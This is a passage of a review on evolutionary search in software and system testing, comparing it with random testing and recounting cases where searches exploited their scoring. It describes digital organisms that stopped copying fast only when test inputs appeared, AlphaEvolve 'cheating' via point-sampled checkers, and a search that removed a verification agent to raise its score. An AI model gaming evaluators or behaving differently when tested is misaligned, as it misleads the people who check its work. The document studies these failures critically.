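Test suites have the same kind of gap. GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, scores each candidate by how many of the user's tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, because the people who wrote them had not foreseen a repair that discarded the numbers.

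In another program-repair experiment, the researchers supplied text files with the correct output and scored candidates by how closely their output matched it. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores at once, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the scoring function gave a perfect score when there was nothing to compare against. Every other candidate then got a perfect score too, so selection could no longer favour one over another.

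Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. His experiment had no explicit fitness function, but organisms that copied themselves faster left more descendants. Performing certain tasks could make an organism run faster and therefore copy itself faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations separately from this effect, so he tried to remove every mutation that increased the copying rate. After each mutation, the system paused, ran the mutant in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

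The copying rates stayed level at first and then rose anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test and had not foreseen that mutants could behave differently on them. The survivors stopped copying whenever the test inputs appeared, so the check did not detect their higher speed. He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution the normal environment used. This helped, but some organisms now performed the useful tasks only part of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the check, after which it could copy itself faster than its rivals. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent as the organisms ran.

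This is probably the most worrying of the stories for testers, because a filter that deletes whatever misbehaves during a test favours candidates that misbehave only outside the test.

### Solutions that nobody had in mind

Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. They used MAP-Elites, a form of quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate for each of many kinds of behaviour instead of one overall best. In simulation, they measured the fraction of time each foot touched the ground and searched for the fastest gait for every combination of those six fractions. In one combination, no foot ever touched the ground. The team assumed that this combination would stay empty, but the search found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows.

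The team had not foreseen that another part of the leg could carry the robot. They also ignored the first few tenths of a second of each run, which gave the robot time to turn over. Unlike Feldt's brake, the gait satisfies the scoring rule without breaking the simulator. The team deserves part of the credit for the discovery, because the search kept an elbow-walker only in a place they had reserved for one. A search for speed alone would probably have discarded any elbow-walker slower than an ordinary gait.

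Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, as he had hoped. When he examined it, he was surprised to find that it worked only at the temperature of his lab and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. He had also not foreseen that disabling elements with no connection to the main circuit would make it perform worse. This happened because the search had made use of subtle electromagnetic coupling between the parts. Thompson is not a co-author of the collection, so this account is second-hand.

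Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici gave robots two wheels and two light sensors, and used evolution to set the strengths of the connections between the sensors and the wheels. They wanted to know whether evolution would find the textbook design, in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel and so steers the robot towards the light. Some of the robots instead backed into the light, and others reached it by spinning in lopsided circles.

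Watson and Ficici had not foreseen that an extremely large share of the possible settings would make the robot spin. The textbook behaviour needs a delicate balance that few settings provide, so random changes are far more likely to produce a spinner. Spinners also worked better at high speeds, tolerated differences between individual robots, and got stuck in corners less often. But if spinners are that common, random sampling would probably have found one quickly too. The anecdote doesn't include such a comparison, so it gives little reason to credit selection with the discovery.

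### When a language model proposes the changes

Some recent evolutionary searches replace random mutation with a language model that rewrites code. One is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tried on more than 50 mathematical problems. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts to improve, and provides a function that scores any version of it. The system prompts the model with earlier programs and their scores from a database, and the model proposes edits. The system then runs and scores the edited program and adds it to the database.

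AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of the problems and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 7 × 7 = 49. Novikov and colleagues describe the new procedure as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar, open-source system from another group that matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

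Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report a larger trial in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. The team, which included Terence Tao, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The team set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly and those where AlphaEvolve did worse than earlier work. This makes the trial much more informative than a collection of successes, although the results are per problem, and one problem may have taken several attempts.

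Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was a checker that tested a condition only at selected points, although the condition had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the checker tests it only at whole numbers. The function −sin²(πx) would pass, because it is zero at every whole number, even though it is negative everywhere else. GenProg's sorting test had a similar gap, though here the mutations come from a language model.

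Mathematics sometimes allows a much stronger check. For one of the constructions in this trial, a second AI system derived a proof and a third translated it into a formal language so that a computer could verify it. This was possible only because the proof was fairly elementary. For a harder construction, the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

### Whether this still takes little domain knowledge

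Michalski wrote that people can use the standard operators without knowing anything about the problem area. That may still be true of people who run AlphaEvolve, but AlphaEvolve's mutation operator contains a great deal of knowledge. Georgiev and colleagues describe its mutations as "not random character flips but intelligent, syntactically-aware modifications", which draw on the logic of the parent programs and the user's advice.

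The model may even have seen the answer in training. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tackled 11 problems in computer systems research, mainly using OpenEvolve, an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve's design. One problem was to order database transactions so that they conflict as little as possible. Starting from a random ordering, the search arrived at the best published method for the standard version of the problem. Cheng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the method from the paper that introduced it, a problem known as contamination.

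In another task, the search had to spread work evenly across many processors. It found a zigzag pattern that a leading AI laboratory had used in private code. Cheng and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the model had seen that code. This is better evidence of discovery, but the general idea isn't obscure, since sports leagues use the same zigzag when they reverse the order of teams in alternate rounds of a draft.

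Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one example, it searched for Nikodym sets that were as small as possible. A set of points in a finite geometry is a Nikodym set if every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In certain planes with q² points, AlphaEvolve at first left out only on the order of q log q points. The team ran the experiment again and told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, without explaining how. It immediately left out a small fraction of q^1.5 points, and eventually found sets that left out the full q^1.5 or so.

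Estimates of the human effort vary a lot. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which looks at how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring schemes that guided it to valid solutions. The difference may partly reflect experience, since Adam Zsolt Wagner, a member of Georgiev's team, helped to build AlphaEvolve. Engineering users bring expertise too. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which is about speeding up calculations with encrypted data, a programmer starts the workflow by providing expert-guided instructions, example code and an evaluator.

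So "little domain knowledge" now describes, at best, how much the user has to type in rather than the whole method, because the model that proposes the changes may encode more knowledge of the problem than the user has.

This also makes it harder to say what evolution contributes. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists recent results in which people solved open problems by working directly with a language model, including one by Donald Knuth. The model accounts for some of AlphaEvolve's success, and measuring how much requires comparing AlphaEvolve with simpler ways of using the same model.

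### The failures behind the successes

Cheng and colleagues report impressive results on several of their 11 tasks, including scheduling computing jobs on cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at any moment. The best scheduling policy the search found saved an average of 7% more than the best published method and met every deadline. It appeared in round 389 of 400, so a user who stopped at round 350 would have missed it.

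They also describe what went wrong. A language model sorted 420 records of their runs by type of failure, giving the rough shares below. The last share is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate did not run properly | About a third | Code that would not compile; too much time or memory |
| The search stopped making progress | Roughly half | Settling early on a mediocre solution; near-identical candidates; contradictory edits |
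| The candidate ran but did not solve the problem | About a sixth | Ignoring a constraint; fitting only the test data; exploiting the score |

These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how likely a run is to fail. They do suggest that programs exploiting their score, though entertaining, are a small part of what goes wrong. Far more often, the search gets stuck. People rarely tell stories about that, but a tester whose search gets stuck will report that it found no failure in the system being tested.

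A search that exploits its scoring rule can make a system worse. One search tried to improve a team of AI agents that write software together. The score was 1/(1 + f), where f was the number of failures that an automatic judge found in the team's work, including failures of verification. The team's success rate on a programming benchmark rose from 40% to 47% in one version of the experiment and to 53% in another. A third version let the search change the number and types of agents. The search removed the agent responsible for verification, and the success rate fell to 30%. If a team has four recorded failures and one concerns verification, removing the verifier can raise the score from 0.20 to 0.25 even though the software gets worse.

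Cheng and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on what such systems can do, because different students ran the case studies without much tuning. That is plausible for the best result one could eventually get, but it is little guide to what to expect from a single run. Their headline figures also need some care, because they give the speed-up over the private load-balancing implementation as twofold in one place and fivefold in another.

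### Why the stories give no rate

The collection by Lehman and colleagues can't support their conclusion that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". People with the best stories had the most reason to answer the call, people whose searches had found what they expected had nothing to send in, and the organisers then chose among the answers. If the researchers on the mailing lists had run 300 experiments between them, 90 stories would suggest that surprises are common. But the same 90 stories could have come from 300,000 experiments, in which case surprises might be very rare.

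Published papers have a similar problem, because researchers by convention report the final successful experiments as if they had run no others. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised. A survey would be a clear improvement, though it would still depend on self-reports.

The anecdotes are good evidence that surprises happen. One well-documented case is enough to show this, and several come with videos, published papers or a bug that the researchers identified and fixed.

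Some readers will feel they would have predicted these results. Lehman and colleagues warn that this may be hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning of it. An empty list, for example, looks like an obvious loophole once someone has pointed it out. They ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway and argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise.

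A researcher can be sincerely surprised by a result that someone else could have predicted. Numerical overflow, for example, is a familiar bug that another programmer might have guarded against. Marc Schoenauer's team evolved models of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and were delighted by the high scores until a specialist told them that nobody with even the slightest experience of seismic data could take the models seriously. Lehman and colleagues also observe that researchers develop better intuitions with practice, so a count of surprises would partly measure how experienced the researchers were.

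Testers instead need to know a search's detection power, which is the probability that it would find a failure of a given kind if one existed. Estimating this requires counting the faults that searches missed as well as those they found, but people can't report faults that are still unknown.

The missing part could be large, as one of the stories suggests. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari game Q\*bert. One player completed the first level in a particular sequence, and the game then failed to move on and kept awarding points. The record score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. People had been playing Q\*bert for decades, and groups at OpenAI and Uber had already applied evolutionary algorithms to Atari games. Yet the bug was new even to the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version.

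### Real faults and flaws in the set-up

The search in Q\*bert found a real fault in a released game, while the one in Feldt's experiment found a flaw in the simulator that would not exist on a real carrier. In both cases, selection favoured whatever raised the score, whether the fault was in the system under test or in the equipment around it. Someone therefore has to investigate each reported failure to find out which it is.

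A flaw in the test equipment can also draw the search away from real faults, as unavoidable collisions can in the braking test. If the simulator wrongly records a collision whenever the car touches a certain kerb, selection fills the population with scenarios that include that kerb. The tester then has a long list of false failures and very little information about the brakes.

A successful search can hide a fault. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved controllers that moved a simulated robot arm to a target. After they modified the simulator, evolution still succeeded but took five times as long. They watched the arm and saw it slowly turn its elbow away from the target, then whip it back so that the whole robot swung round. The change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The final score did not reveal this, and they found the fault only because the search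 had been unusually slow and they watched the arm.

Fixing one loophole does not show that no others remain. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces as the score. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model and tried again. The new arrangement also had a very low energy but violated a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration. If the second search had found nothing strange, they might have concluded that the model was now sound, when the remaining flaw could have just been harder to find.

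## Controlled comparisons with random testing in software

Researchers can measure what selection contributes by running evolutionary search and random sampling on the same problems with the same budget. This comparison is convenient in software because programs are plentiful and a test often takes only a fraction of a second.

### What a fair comparison needs

Giving two methods the same budget is hard because the budget can be counted in tests or in seconds. *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (2025), a literature review, cites an experiment on the triangle program in which random testing needed about 94 seconds and 4,863,962 tests to cover every path, while a genetic algorithm needed 1.88 seconds and 39 tests. Random testing used about 125,000 times as many tests but took only 50 times as long, because each of the genetic algorithm's tests took about 2,500 times as long to run. The figure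 of 39 also looks doubtful, since a population of ten would complete fewer than four generations in that many tests. It may be the number of tests the search kept rather than the number it ran.

Whether to give evolutionary search and random testing equal runs or equal time depends on how long each test takes. If each run takes a minute in a driving simulator, both methods should get the same number of runs. If a test takes microseconds, the time an evolutionary search spends copying and sorting candidates matters, and equal time is fairer.

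Both methods also depend on luck. Suppose two identical searches each find a certain fault in 30% of runs. If someone runs each once, there is a 42% chance that exactly one finds the fault and looks better. In *A practical guide for using statistical tests to assess randomized algorithms* (2011), Arcuri and Briand reviewed papers published in selected software engineering venues in 2009 and found that most of those using randomised algorithms did not account properly for chance. A later version, *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms*, added papers from 2010 and came to much the same conclusion.

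With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so researchers should also report how large the difference is. A common measure, written A12, is the probability that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to win. Suppose an evolutionary search covers 60%, 70% and 80% of a program in three runs, while random testing covers 50%, 70% and 75%. Of the nine pairs, the evolutionary search wins five and ties one, so A12 is 5.5/9, or 0.61.

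Measuring detection power also requires programs with known faults. Many studies measure code coverage instead, which is easier but only indirectly related to finding faults.

### Random and genetic search on Java classes

Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues (2015) compared random and genetic search in *Random or Genetic Algorithm Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?* They sampled 1,000 classes, the units of code that make up a Java program, from 110 open-source projects and were able to use 978. Every method ran inside EvoSuite, so all of them built and executed tests the same way. Each method had two minutes per class, and the team repeated the experiment 50 times. They measured branch coverage, the share of the true and false outcomes of a program's conditions that the tests reach.

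The random method generated tests one at a time and kept any that reached a new branch. The genetic algorithm and one version of the random method used seeding, which means trying numbers and text strings from the code under test as inputs. In a 2018 extension, *Random or Evolutionary Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?*, Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 runs per class and added a second evolutionary method, chemical reaction optimisation.

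| Method | Average coverage, 2015 (978 classes) | Average coverage, 2018 (975 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 67.84% | 69.10% |
| Chemical reaction optimisation | not included | 68.87% |
| Random with seeding | 67.94% | 68.76% |
| Random without seeding | 65.22% | 65.22% |

In a 2015 comparison, seeding random testing with constants read from the program raised its average coverage by 2.7 points, while switching from seeded random testing to the genetic algorithm made almost no difference. Comparing the genetic algorithm with unseeded random testing would therefore have overstated the benefit of evolution, because most of the gain came from seeding.

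Results in the 2015 experiment varied by class. The genetic algorithm did significantly better than seeded random testing on 122 classes and significantly worse on 81, and the two had identical average coverage on 612. The average A12 was 0.51.

The likely reason is that most branches in these programs give the search no gradient to follow. If a condition compares an input directly with 1,000, the search can score 990 as closer than 500 and move towards the target. If the program first stores the answer as true or false and then checks the stored value, 990 and 500 get the same score. The same happens when a program checks whether an object exists. Shamshiri and colleagues counted the types of comparison in the compiled code and found that fewer than a third could provide any gradient.

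Selection helped on branches with a gradient, where the genetic algorithm covered 5,156 and seeded random testing covered 4,581. The genetic algorithm did worse on branches without a gradient, covering 3,603 against 3,979, because it spent much of its time varying existing tests while random testing kept producing new ones.

The genetic algorithm could also lose useful tests it had found, because each of its candidates was a whole set of tests. Suppose one set reaches branches A and B, while another reaches B, C and D. The second has a better score, so selection may discard the first, along with the only test that reaches A. The random method did not have this problem because it kept every useful test.

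In the 2018 experiment, the team fixed this by adding an archive that stores tests for the branches already reached. The archive raised the number of classes on which the genetic algorithm beat seeded random testing from 114 to 163, and reduced the number on which it lost from 103 to 75. An experimenter who left out this simple bookkeeping could easily have blamed the poor result on evolutionary search.

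Random testing had a small advantage in the original experiment because it executed 1.3 times as many statements as the genetic algorithm in the same two minutes. Shamshiri and colleagues found that giving the genetic algorithm 30% more time made little difference. After ten minutes, the genetic algorithm had reached 70% coverage and random testing 68.3%.

### Harder classes and better algorithms

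Campos, Ge and colleagues (2018) got a more favourable result in *An empirical evaluation of evolutionary algorithms for unit test suite generation*. They compared 13 evolutionary algorithms with two random methods, again inside EvoSuite, on 308 classes that earlier researchers had chosen for being non-trivial. These classes came from a larger collection that averaged 259 branches per class, compared with about 27 in Shamshiri and colleagues' sample. Each method ran 30 times, with one minute per class each time. All the evolutionary algorithms used an archive.

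The team tried two goals, branch coverage alone and a combination of eight coverage criteria. These are some of the results:

| Method | Branch coverage alone | Eight criteria together |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 69% | 45% |
| Random search over whole test suites | 73% | 64% |
| Standard genetic algorithm | 79% | 76% |
| DynaMOSA | 82% | 86% |
| 1+(λ,λ) genetic algorithm | 61% | 54% |

DynaMOSA evolves individual tests and treats each branch or other item to cover as a separate objective. Its advantage over random testing is much larger when there are many objectives. The 1+(λ,λ) genetic algorithm, which keeps a single candidate and relies heavily on crossover, did worse than random testing on branch coverage. Whether evolution beats random testing therefore depends on the evolutionary algorithm, and trying several but reporting only the best biases the comparison in evolution's favour.

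Campos and colleagues calculated these percentages by scaling the coverage of each class from the worst any run achieved (0%) to the best (100%). If the runs on a class range from 90% to 94% coverage, a run with 93% counts as 75%. This scaling is reasonable for ranking algorithms, but it magnifies small differences, so the gaps in this table aren't comparable with those in the previous one.

The team also measured how many small artificial faults the tests detected. When the goal was branch coverage alone, DynaMOSA's tests caught 47% and those from random testing caught 43%, a much smaller gap than in coverage.

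Campos and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the 2015 one because they used an archive and more complex classes. That seems right, and it makes the two findings compatible. Both findings fit Arcuri's advice to start with random tests. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) also reports that random testing does at least as well as more sophisticated searches on container classes, which store collections of data.

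Competitions between testing tools can't show whether evolutionary search is better than random testing, because the tools differ in more than their search. An earlier study found that EvoSuite did much better than Randoop, a random testing tool, but Shamshiri and colleagues attribute most of the difference to engineering, such as Randoop's lack of seeding. EvoSuite's entry in a 2022 competition used DynaMOSA, an evolutionary algorithm, but also did a lot of processing before and after the search to remove unreliable and redundant tests.

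### From coverage to real faults

A test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. Suppose a shop should give a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but the program gives it only on orders above 100. Tests with orders of 50 and 150 euros cover both outcomes of the condition and pass. To expose the mistake, a test must use an order of exactly 100 euros and check the price.

In *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, Shamshiri, Just and colleagues tested EvoSuite, Randoop and a commercial tool called Agitar on 357 real faults from Java projects. The faults came from Defects4J, which provides a faulty and a corrected version of the program for each fault. The researchers generated ten test suites per tool and fault, and removed flaky tests, which can fail even on a correct program.

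Together the tools detected about half the faults, counting a fault as detected if any suite caught it, but most individual suites missed the fault in the program they were testing. If each suite has a 20% chance of catching a particular fault, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent suites catches it, but a tester who runs one tool once has only the 20% chance.

The set-up also made faults easier for the tools to detect than they are in ordinary testing. The researchers generated the tests from the corrected program and then ran them on the faulty one, so the corrected program acted as the oracle. A tester looking for unknown faults has no corrected version. If a tool generates tests from the shop's faulty program, it may record full price as the expected answer for an order of 100 euros, and the test will pass.

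A smaller study supports the same conclusion. In *Detecting Real Faults in the Gson Library Through Search-Based Unit Test Generation*, Gay identified 16 real faults in a library for handling data files, and tests from EvoSuite detected seven of them. If these faults were typical, a search by EvoSuite that found no faults in such a library would be weak evidence that it had none.

### Random input on Android apps

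The standard Android software includes Monkey, a tool that sends an app random clicks, touches and gestures. Choudhary, Gorla and Orso (2015) compared it with more sophisticated tools in *Automated Test Input Generation for Android*, and Monkey performed best overall. Wang and colleagues later obtained the same ranking on industrial apps.

This is less direct evidence about evolutionary search than the EvoSuite experiments. Most of the tools compared with Monkey in the first comparison explored an app by modelling its screens or analysing its code, and each was a separate tool with its own engineering problems. Monkey also runs quickly and has few requirements, which helps considerably when every tool gets the same amount of time.

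Monkey still covered less than half the code in both open-source and industrial apps. *Seven Reasons Why* investigates what limited its coverage on 68 benchmarks and argues that tool developers have focused too much on exploration strategy. For example, no strategy can get past an opening login screen unless someone has supplied a password. Switching from random input to evolutionary search wouldn't provide that small piece of domain knowledge.

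### Rewarding novelty

When progress towards the goal is a misleading score, a search can stop rewarding it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this idea in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved neural networks that steered simulated robots through mazes. One version rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. Another, called novelty search, rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished, whether or not this brought them nearer the exit.

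The harder maze was deceptive because it had dead ends close to the exit. A robot stuck in one scored well, while a robot on the correct route first had to move away from the exit and scored worse. Novelty search solved this maze in nearly every run, and the search that rewarded progress toward the exit rarely did. Lehman and Stanley kept the robots, the maze and the method of varying the networks the same, so the difference came from the reward. They also tried choosing parents at random, which did about as badly as rewarding progress. Novelty search therefore needed its feedback, even though that feedback contained no information about the exit.

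Wegener's TRAP function, whose score leads away from the string of all ones, illustrates why this works and how much depends on the measure of novelty. Suppose a search ignores that score and stores one string for each number of ones it has seen. In each round it picks a stored string at random and mutates it as the (1+1) EA does. With 20 bits it can store at most 21 strings, so the chance of picking the one with the most ones is at least 1 in 21. On average, the search therefore needs at most 21 times the earlier bound of 196 evaluations, or about 4,100, to find the string of all ones. Blind sampling needs about a million on average, and the (1+1) EA needs about 10^26.

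But if the search treats every different string as a new kind, it has about a million kinds to collect and can do little better than blind sampling. Someone had to know that it was useful to group the strings by their number of ones. Finishing position was a similarly good choice for the maze, because the task was to reach a position and the walls limited the number of possible positions.

Lehman and Stanley removed the limit on where robots could go by opening the maze's outer wall. Robots could then be novel by wandering further into the empty space outside, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. It can fail in the same way on a large software system, where it can keep finding new behaviours but very few of them are faults.

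Novelty search can also miss a fault when its description of behaviour leaves out something the fault depends on. In the earlier example of sun glare, every harmless sun direction produces the same run, so a search that describes behaviour by the movements of the car and pedestrian does not favour untried directions.

### When a language model writes the variations

A good baseline for systems such as AlphaEvolve is repeated sampling, which means asking the same language model for many independent programs, scoring them in the same way, and keeping the best.

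Repeated sampling can match the result of an evolutionary search even when each request is unlikely to. If each request has a 1% chance of producing a program as good as the one evolution found, 400 requests have a 98% chance of producing at least one. If the chance per request is 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 33%. The scheduling search that Cheng and colleagues ran for 400 rounds could have been in either situation, and its final result alone doesn't show which.

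In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared simple baselines, including repeated sampling, with more elaborate evolutionary systems. They tested them on mathematical bounds, machine-learning competitions and the design of agent scaffolds, which are programs that organise a language model's work. The simple methods matched or beat the evolutionary systems in all three areas. On the mathematical problems, how people set up the search space and what knowledge they put in the prompt mattered more than the evolutionary algorithm.

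In the work on scaffolds, the search selected designs that were not the best, because scores on small test sets were noisy. If 100 scaffolds all have a true success rate of 50% and each is scored on its own 50 questions, the best score will be around 68% by luck alone. Evolution makes this worse if it then uses its budget on variations of the lucky scaffold.

Evolution may still help on problems where a good program needs many improvements in sequence. Repeated sampling should struggle there because it can't build on a partial success. To credit evolution with solving such a problem, researchers need to show that the same model fails without it when given the same number of model calls and evaluations.

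### Hidden weaknesses in evolved programs

Even if evolution is responsible for a high score, the winning program may be worse on inputs its evaluator never tried. In *AICHILLES*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 30 programs that language models had evolved for five tasks in computer systems, including transaction scheduling and spreading work across processors. Each program had the highest score in its evolutionary run. The researchers searched for valid workloads on which it did worse than the human-written program it had started from.

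They found 49 distinct weaknesses. Of these, 25 involved running time, 11 memory, seven crashes or other failures to produce a valid result, and six the quality of the answer. One evolved program assigned copies of heavily used components to processors in batches of up to 20, while the original assigned them one at a time. Given only eight components and 288 places for copies, the evolved program made a list of eight, tried to read the ninth item and crashed.

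Another task was to place language models on processors without overloading any of them. The human-written program had 45 lines and made one pass through the models. One evolved program had 456 lines and tried many arrangements. It scored higher on the benchmark, but its running time grew much faster as the number of processors increased.

Some of the weaknesses are less serious than the total suggests. An evolved program counts as having a quality weakness if it scores even slightly lower than the original human program on one valid workload. Two different heuristics will often each do better on some workloads, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorem. The count would be more informative if there were also a search for workloads on which the human program does worse than the evolved one.

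AICHILLES's search is partly evolutionary. A separate language-model agent for each type of weakness varies the workloads, and MAP-Elites keeps those that expose the largest differences. AICHILLES groups workloads by how often each line of the evolved program runs. Zhou and colleagues found fewer distinct weaknesses when they grouped workloads by their parameters or by the paths taken through the code, so here too the results depended on how the search defined "different".

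AICHILLES was compared with four alternatives: random workloads, a mutational search, a property-based testing library and a single language-model agent. Each was given six hours and run five times. The alternatives all received the workload parameters that AICHILLES had extracted, which made the comparison fairer. AICHILLES found up to 12 running-time weaknesses in transaction scheduling, while the alternatives each found at most three on any task and no quality weaknesses.

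This advantage should not be credited to evolution, because the mutational search also scored workloads, kept promising ones and varied them, which makes it evolutionary in the sense used here. AICHILLES differed from it in several ways, including the language model, the separate searches for each type of weakness and the archive. The method of counting may also have helped AICHILLES. Zhou and colleagues treated weaknesses as distinct if they came from different functions, and they identified those functions from the same line counts that AICHILLES used to look for variety.

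On three of the tasks, AICHILLES found its final set of weaknesses within 20 to 30 minutes and nothing new in the remaining hours. It may have found them all, or it may have been stuck. The alternatives also stopped without finding any quality weaknesses, although some existed.

Zhou and colleagues then put AICHILLES inside one of the evolutionary systems. After each new program, it ran 100 rounds of searching for weaknesses, and any program with one received a large penalty. These are the scores on four of the tasks, where higher is better:

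| Task | Human program | Evolved program | Evolved with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on processors | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Scheduling transactions | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Spreading work across processors | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Reordering data for a language model | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |

On the first task, the whole improvement disappeared. On the second, it fell from about 50% to 4%. Much of the original gain on these tasks therefore seems to have come at the expense of something the evaluator did not measure. On the third task, however, the score was better with the penalties. Zhou and colleagues also tried simply warning the model about the four types of weakness, but each type still appeared in some of the resulting programs.

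AICHILLES found no weaknesses in the final programs from the version with penalties. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because evolution had been selecting programs in which AICHILLES found no weaknesses. Ofria's digital organisms similarly evolved to pass his test while still copying themselves faster outside it. A search that had not been used to select the programs would be a better check.

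## Experiments on vehicles, robots, agent teams and language models

Vehicles, robots and teams of agents take much longer to test than Java classes. A single simulator run can last minutes, so a search may run only a few dozen tests. Researchers have compared search with random testing here too, but on fewer systems and usually with fewer repetitions.

### Evolved opponents for a rescue team

Kidney and Denzinger tested a team of two rescue agents that students had written for a university course. The agents move around a simulated city after an earthquake and score points by digging out survivors, some of whom lie under rubble that one agent can't shift alone. Each candidate in the search was a list of 50 actions for each of two other agents in the same city. Some searches rewarded these agents for helping the students' team, and others for keeping its score low.

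One run took about 200 seconds, so a search with seven candidates and ten generations needed around five hours. The table shows the points the students' team scored in three worlds that the researchers designed and three that the simulator generated at random.

| World | Team alone | With a second copy of itself | With evolved helpers | With evolved opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
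| Designed 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Designed 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

Comparing the evolved opponents with the team working alone overstates their effect, because any second team competes for the same survivors. A second copy of the students' team is a fairer comparison (the table gives the better score of the two copies). Against the evolved opponents, the students' team scored only one or two points lower than against a copy of itself in the random worlds, and three to five points lower in the designed worlds.

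Kidney and Denzinger found the most interesting result by looking at the winning runs in the first and third designed worlds. When an opponent came near, the students' agents didn't even try to dig out survivors they could have reached alone. After a while the agents stopped doing anything, although they had enough energy and time to rescue more people. A person had to notice this, because the fitness function only counted points.

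This is good evidence that the students' team had a design problem. It is much weaker evidence that evolutionary search helped find it, because Kidney and Denzinger did not compare it with a search of the same size using random action lists. A search of this size tries only about 70 candidates, and 70 random pairs of opponents might also have included one that confused the team.

The experiment also used targeted operators, which change the actions taken just before the score got worse. Denzinger and Kidney (2006) compared several operators on the same simulator in a follow-up, *Evaluating Different Genetic Operators in the Testing for Unwanted Emergent Behavior*, and found that fairly standard ones were enough to find the unwanted behaviour. This supports the claim that the method needs little domain knowledge, at least in the operators. It also makes the missing comparison with random testing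 more important, because a fault that is easy to find with simple operators may also be easy to find without selection.

### The worst case found and the worst case possible

Three years later the group tested a delivery system in which vehicles coordinate without a central planner. Each job gives off a simulated scent that spreads over a grid, and vehicles head for the job that attracts them most. Hudson and colleagues evolved sequences of jobs for two vehicles on a 10 × 10 grid. The fitness function compared the distance the vehicles travelled with the length of a very good solution for the same jobs.

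They then tested an improved version with an advisor, a component that detects recurring jobs and tells particular vehicles to ignore some of them. Each candidate was a pair of job sequences. The system repeated the first sequence until it had adapted to it, then ran the second. The loss for this version is the distance travelled on the second sequence with the advisor's advice, divided by the distance without it. Each figure in the table comes from five searches.

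| Jobs | Basic system, average loss | Basic system, worst loss | With advisor, average loss | With advisor, worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The basic system typically travelled about 3.5 times as far as necessary on the sequences the search found. In the worst four-job sequence, the vehicles travelled 76.2 units when 15.3 would have been enough. The shorter route has one vehicle do all four jobs in the reverse of their announced order, which requires knowing the jobs in advance. Much of the extra distance therefore comes from not knowing which jobs will come later, as Hudson and colleagues point out. Any other system that learns of jobs one at a time would also travel some extra distance.

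The two halves of the table also have different baselines. A loss of 2 for the advised system means it travelled twice as far as the same system without advice, whose route may be far from the best. One can't multiply 3.5 by 2 to get an overall figure, because the searches found those losses on different sequences.

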